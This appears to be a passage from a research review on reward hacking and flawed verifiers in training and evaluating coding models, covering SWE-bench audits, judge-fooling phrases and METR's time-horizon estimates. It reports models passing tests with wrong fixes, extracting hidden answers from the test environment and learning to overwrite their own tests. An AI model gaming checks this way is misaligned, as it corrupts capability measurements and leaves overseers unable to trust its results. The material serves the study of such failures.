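Luo and colleagues propose the rule that an outcome becomes more common during training if it scores higher, on average, than the outcomes it can replace. Wrong-drawer attempts met this condition because they could replace failures that scored very low. In a second task, cube stacking, only one of three arrangements was exploitable by this rule. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two. Applying the rule requires only attempts by the untrained policy, but someone must first notice and label the suspicious outcome.

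### Flawed tasks in coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues, and a model's code change must pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the audited problems and checked for behaviour the description didn't mention in 18.8%.

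The audit covered only problems on which a strong model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of all 500, and the 362 unaudited problems may include more.

It also isn't a false-negative rate, because the share of correct solutions that fail depends on the model. In one flawed problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution fails unless it uses that name. A model that has memorized the original fix may pass every time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible, and that all the frontier models it tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions.

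OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by software agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a review by engineers found 34.1%. Most of the problems again put correct solutions at a disadvantage. Tests that let incomplete solutions pass were the main problem in only 4.1% of tasks in the first review and 9.4% in the second.

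A model may pass a task even if the task is broken. The best model had passed 80.3% of the public tasks, so if 30% of them are broken, it passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be correct solutions and others false positives, and the pass rate doesn't show which.

### When a model searches for errors

An attacker tests a verifier by searching for any wrong solution that passes, rather than reviewing the tests for visible flaws. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) asked models to find such solutions for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 found, on 22.4% of the tasks, a change that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. The tests were the same, so the higher figure reflects a better search. Both figures count tasks, and both are lower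 limits because a stronger model might succeed on more of them.

The same paper also reports a rate per response. Of 873 solutions it ran from a data set that developers had used to fine-tune a coding model, 19.4% passed their tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the issue. If all of those solutions are wrong, a policy that imitated the data set perfectly would have a false-positive mass of 0.194 on those tasks, even without any search for verifier errors during training.

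Language-model judges can be much easier to exploit than their error rates on ordinary answers suggest. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which responses consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. When a policy was trained against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

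Cheating can also make a capability estimate almost meaningless. The research organisation METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment and using forbidden strategies as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

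| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these estimates as robust. Even the lowest depends on detecting the cheating, and METR notes that the wording of the tasks may affect how often a model cheats. The evaluation can't show whether training against a flawed verifier caused the behaviour, but it does show that a capable model can find and use errors in a carefully built test environment often enough to change its measured performance more than twentyfold.

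### How far small-model evidence reaches

The evidence on how policies change during training comes mostly from small models. The leaky-test study used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the oracle study used models with about 4 billion. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, few use models with more than 32 billion parameters, and most use mathematics.

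The reliance on Qwen matters because old benchmarks may make its models look unusually tolerant of bad rewards. In one study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1, but random rewards did little for Llama models. Researchers still disagree about why. One possible explanation is that the benchmark was in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

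Larger models could do better or worse than the small ones. A stronger model solves more tasks correctly, so it gives the verifier fewer wrong answers to accept and has less to gain from cheating. But it can also find verifier errors that a smaller model would never trigger, as the two attacks on SWE-bench Verified illustrate. The flat false-positive share of the small models is therefore hard to extrapolate to frontier models, especially on long tasks where a model can inspect or alter its test environment.

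The oracle study shows that even small models can exploit some verifiers, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model will do so. In experiments where models could overwrite their own tests, two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifier error on agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps with tools. The evidence on these tasks comes from audits, which can show that an exploit exists but not how often training would lead a policy to use it.
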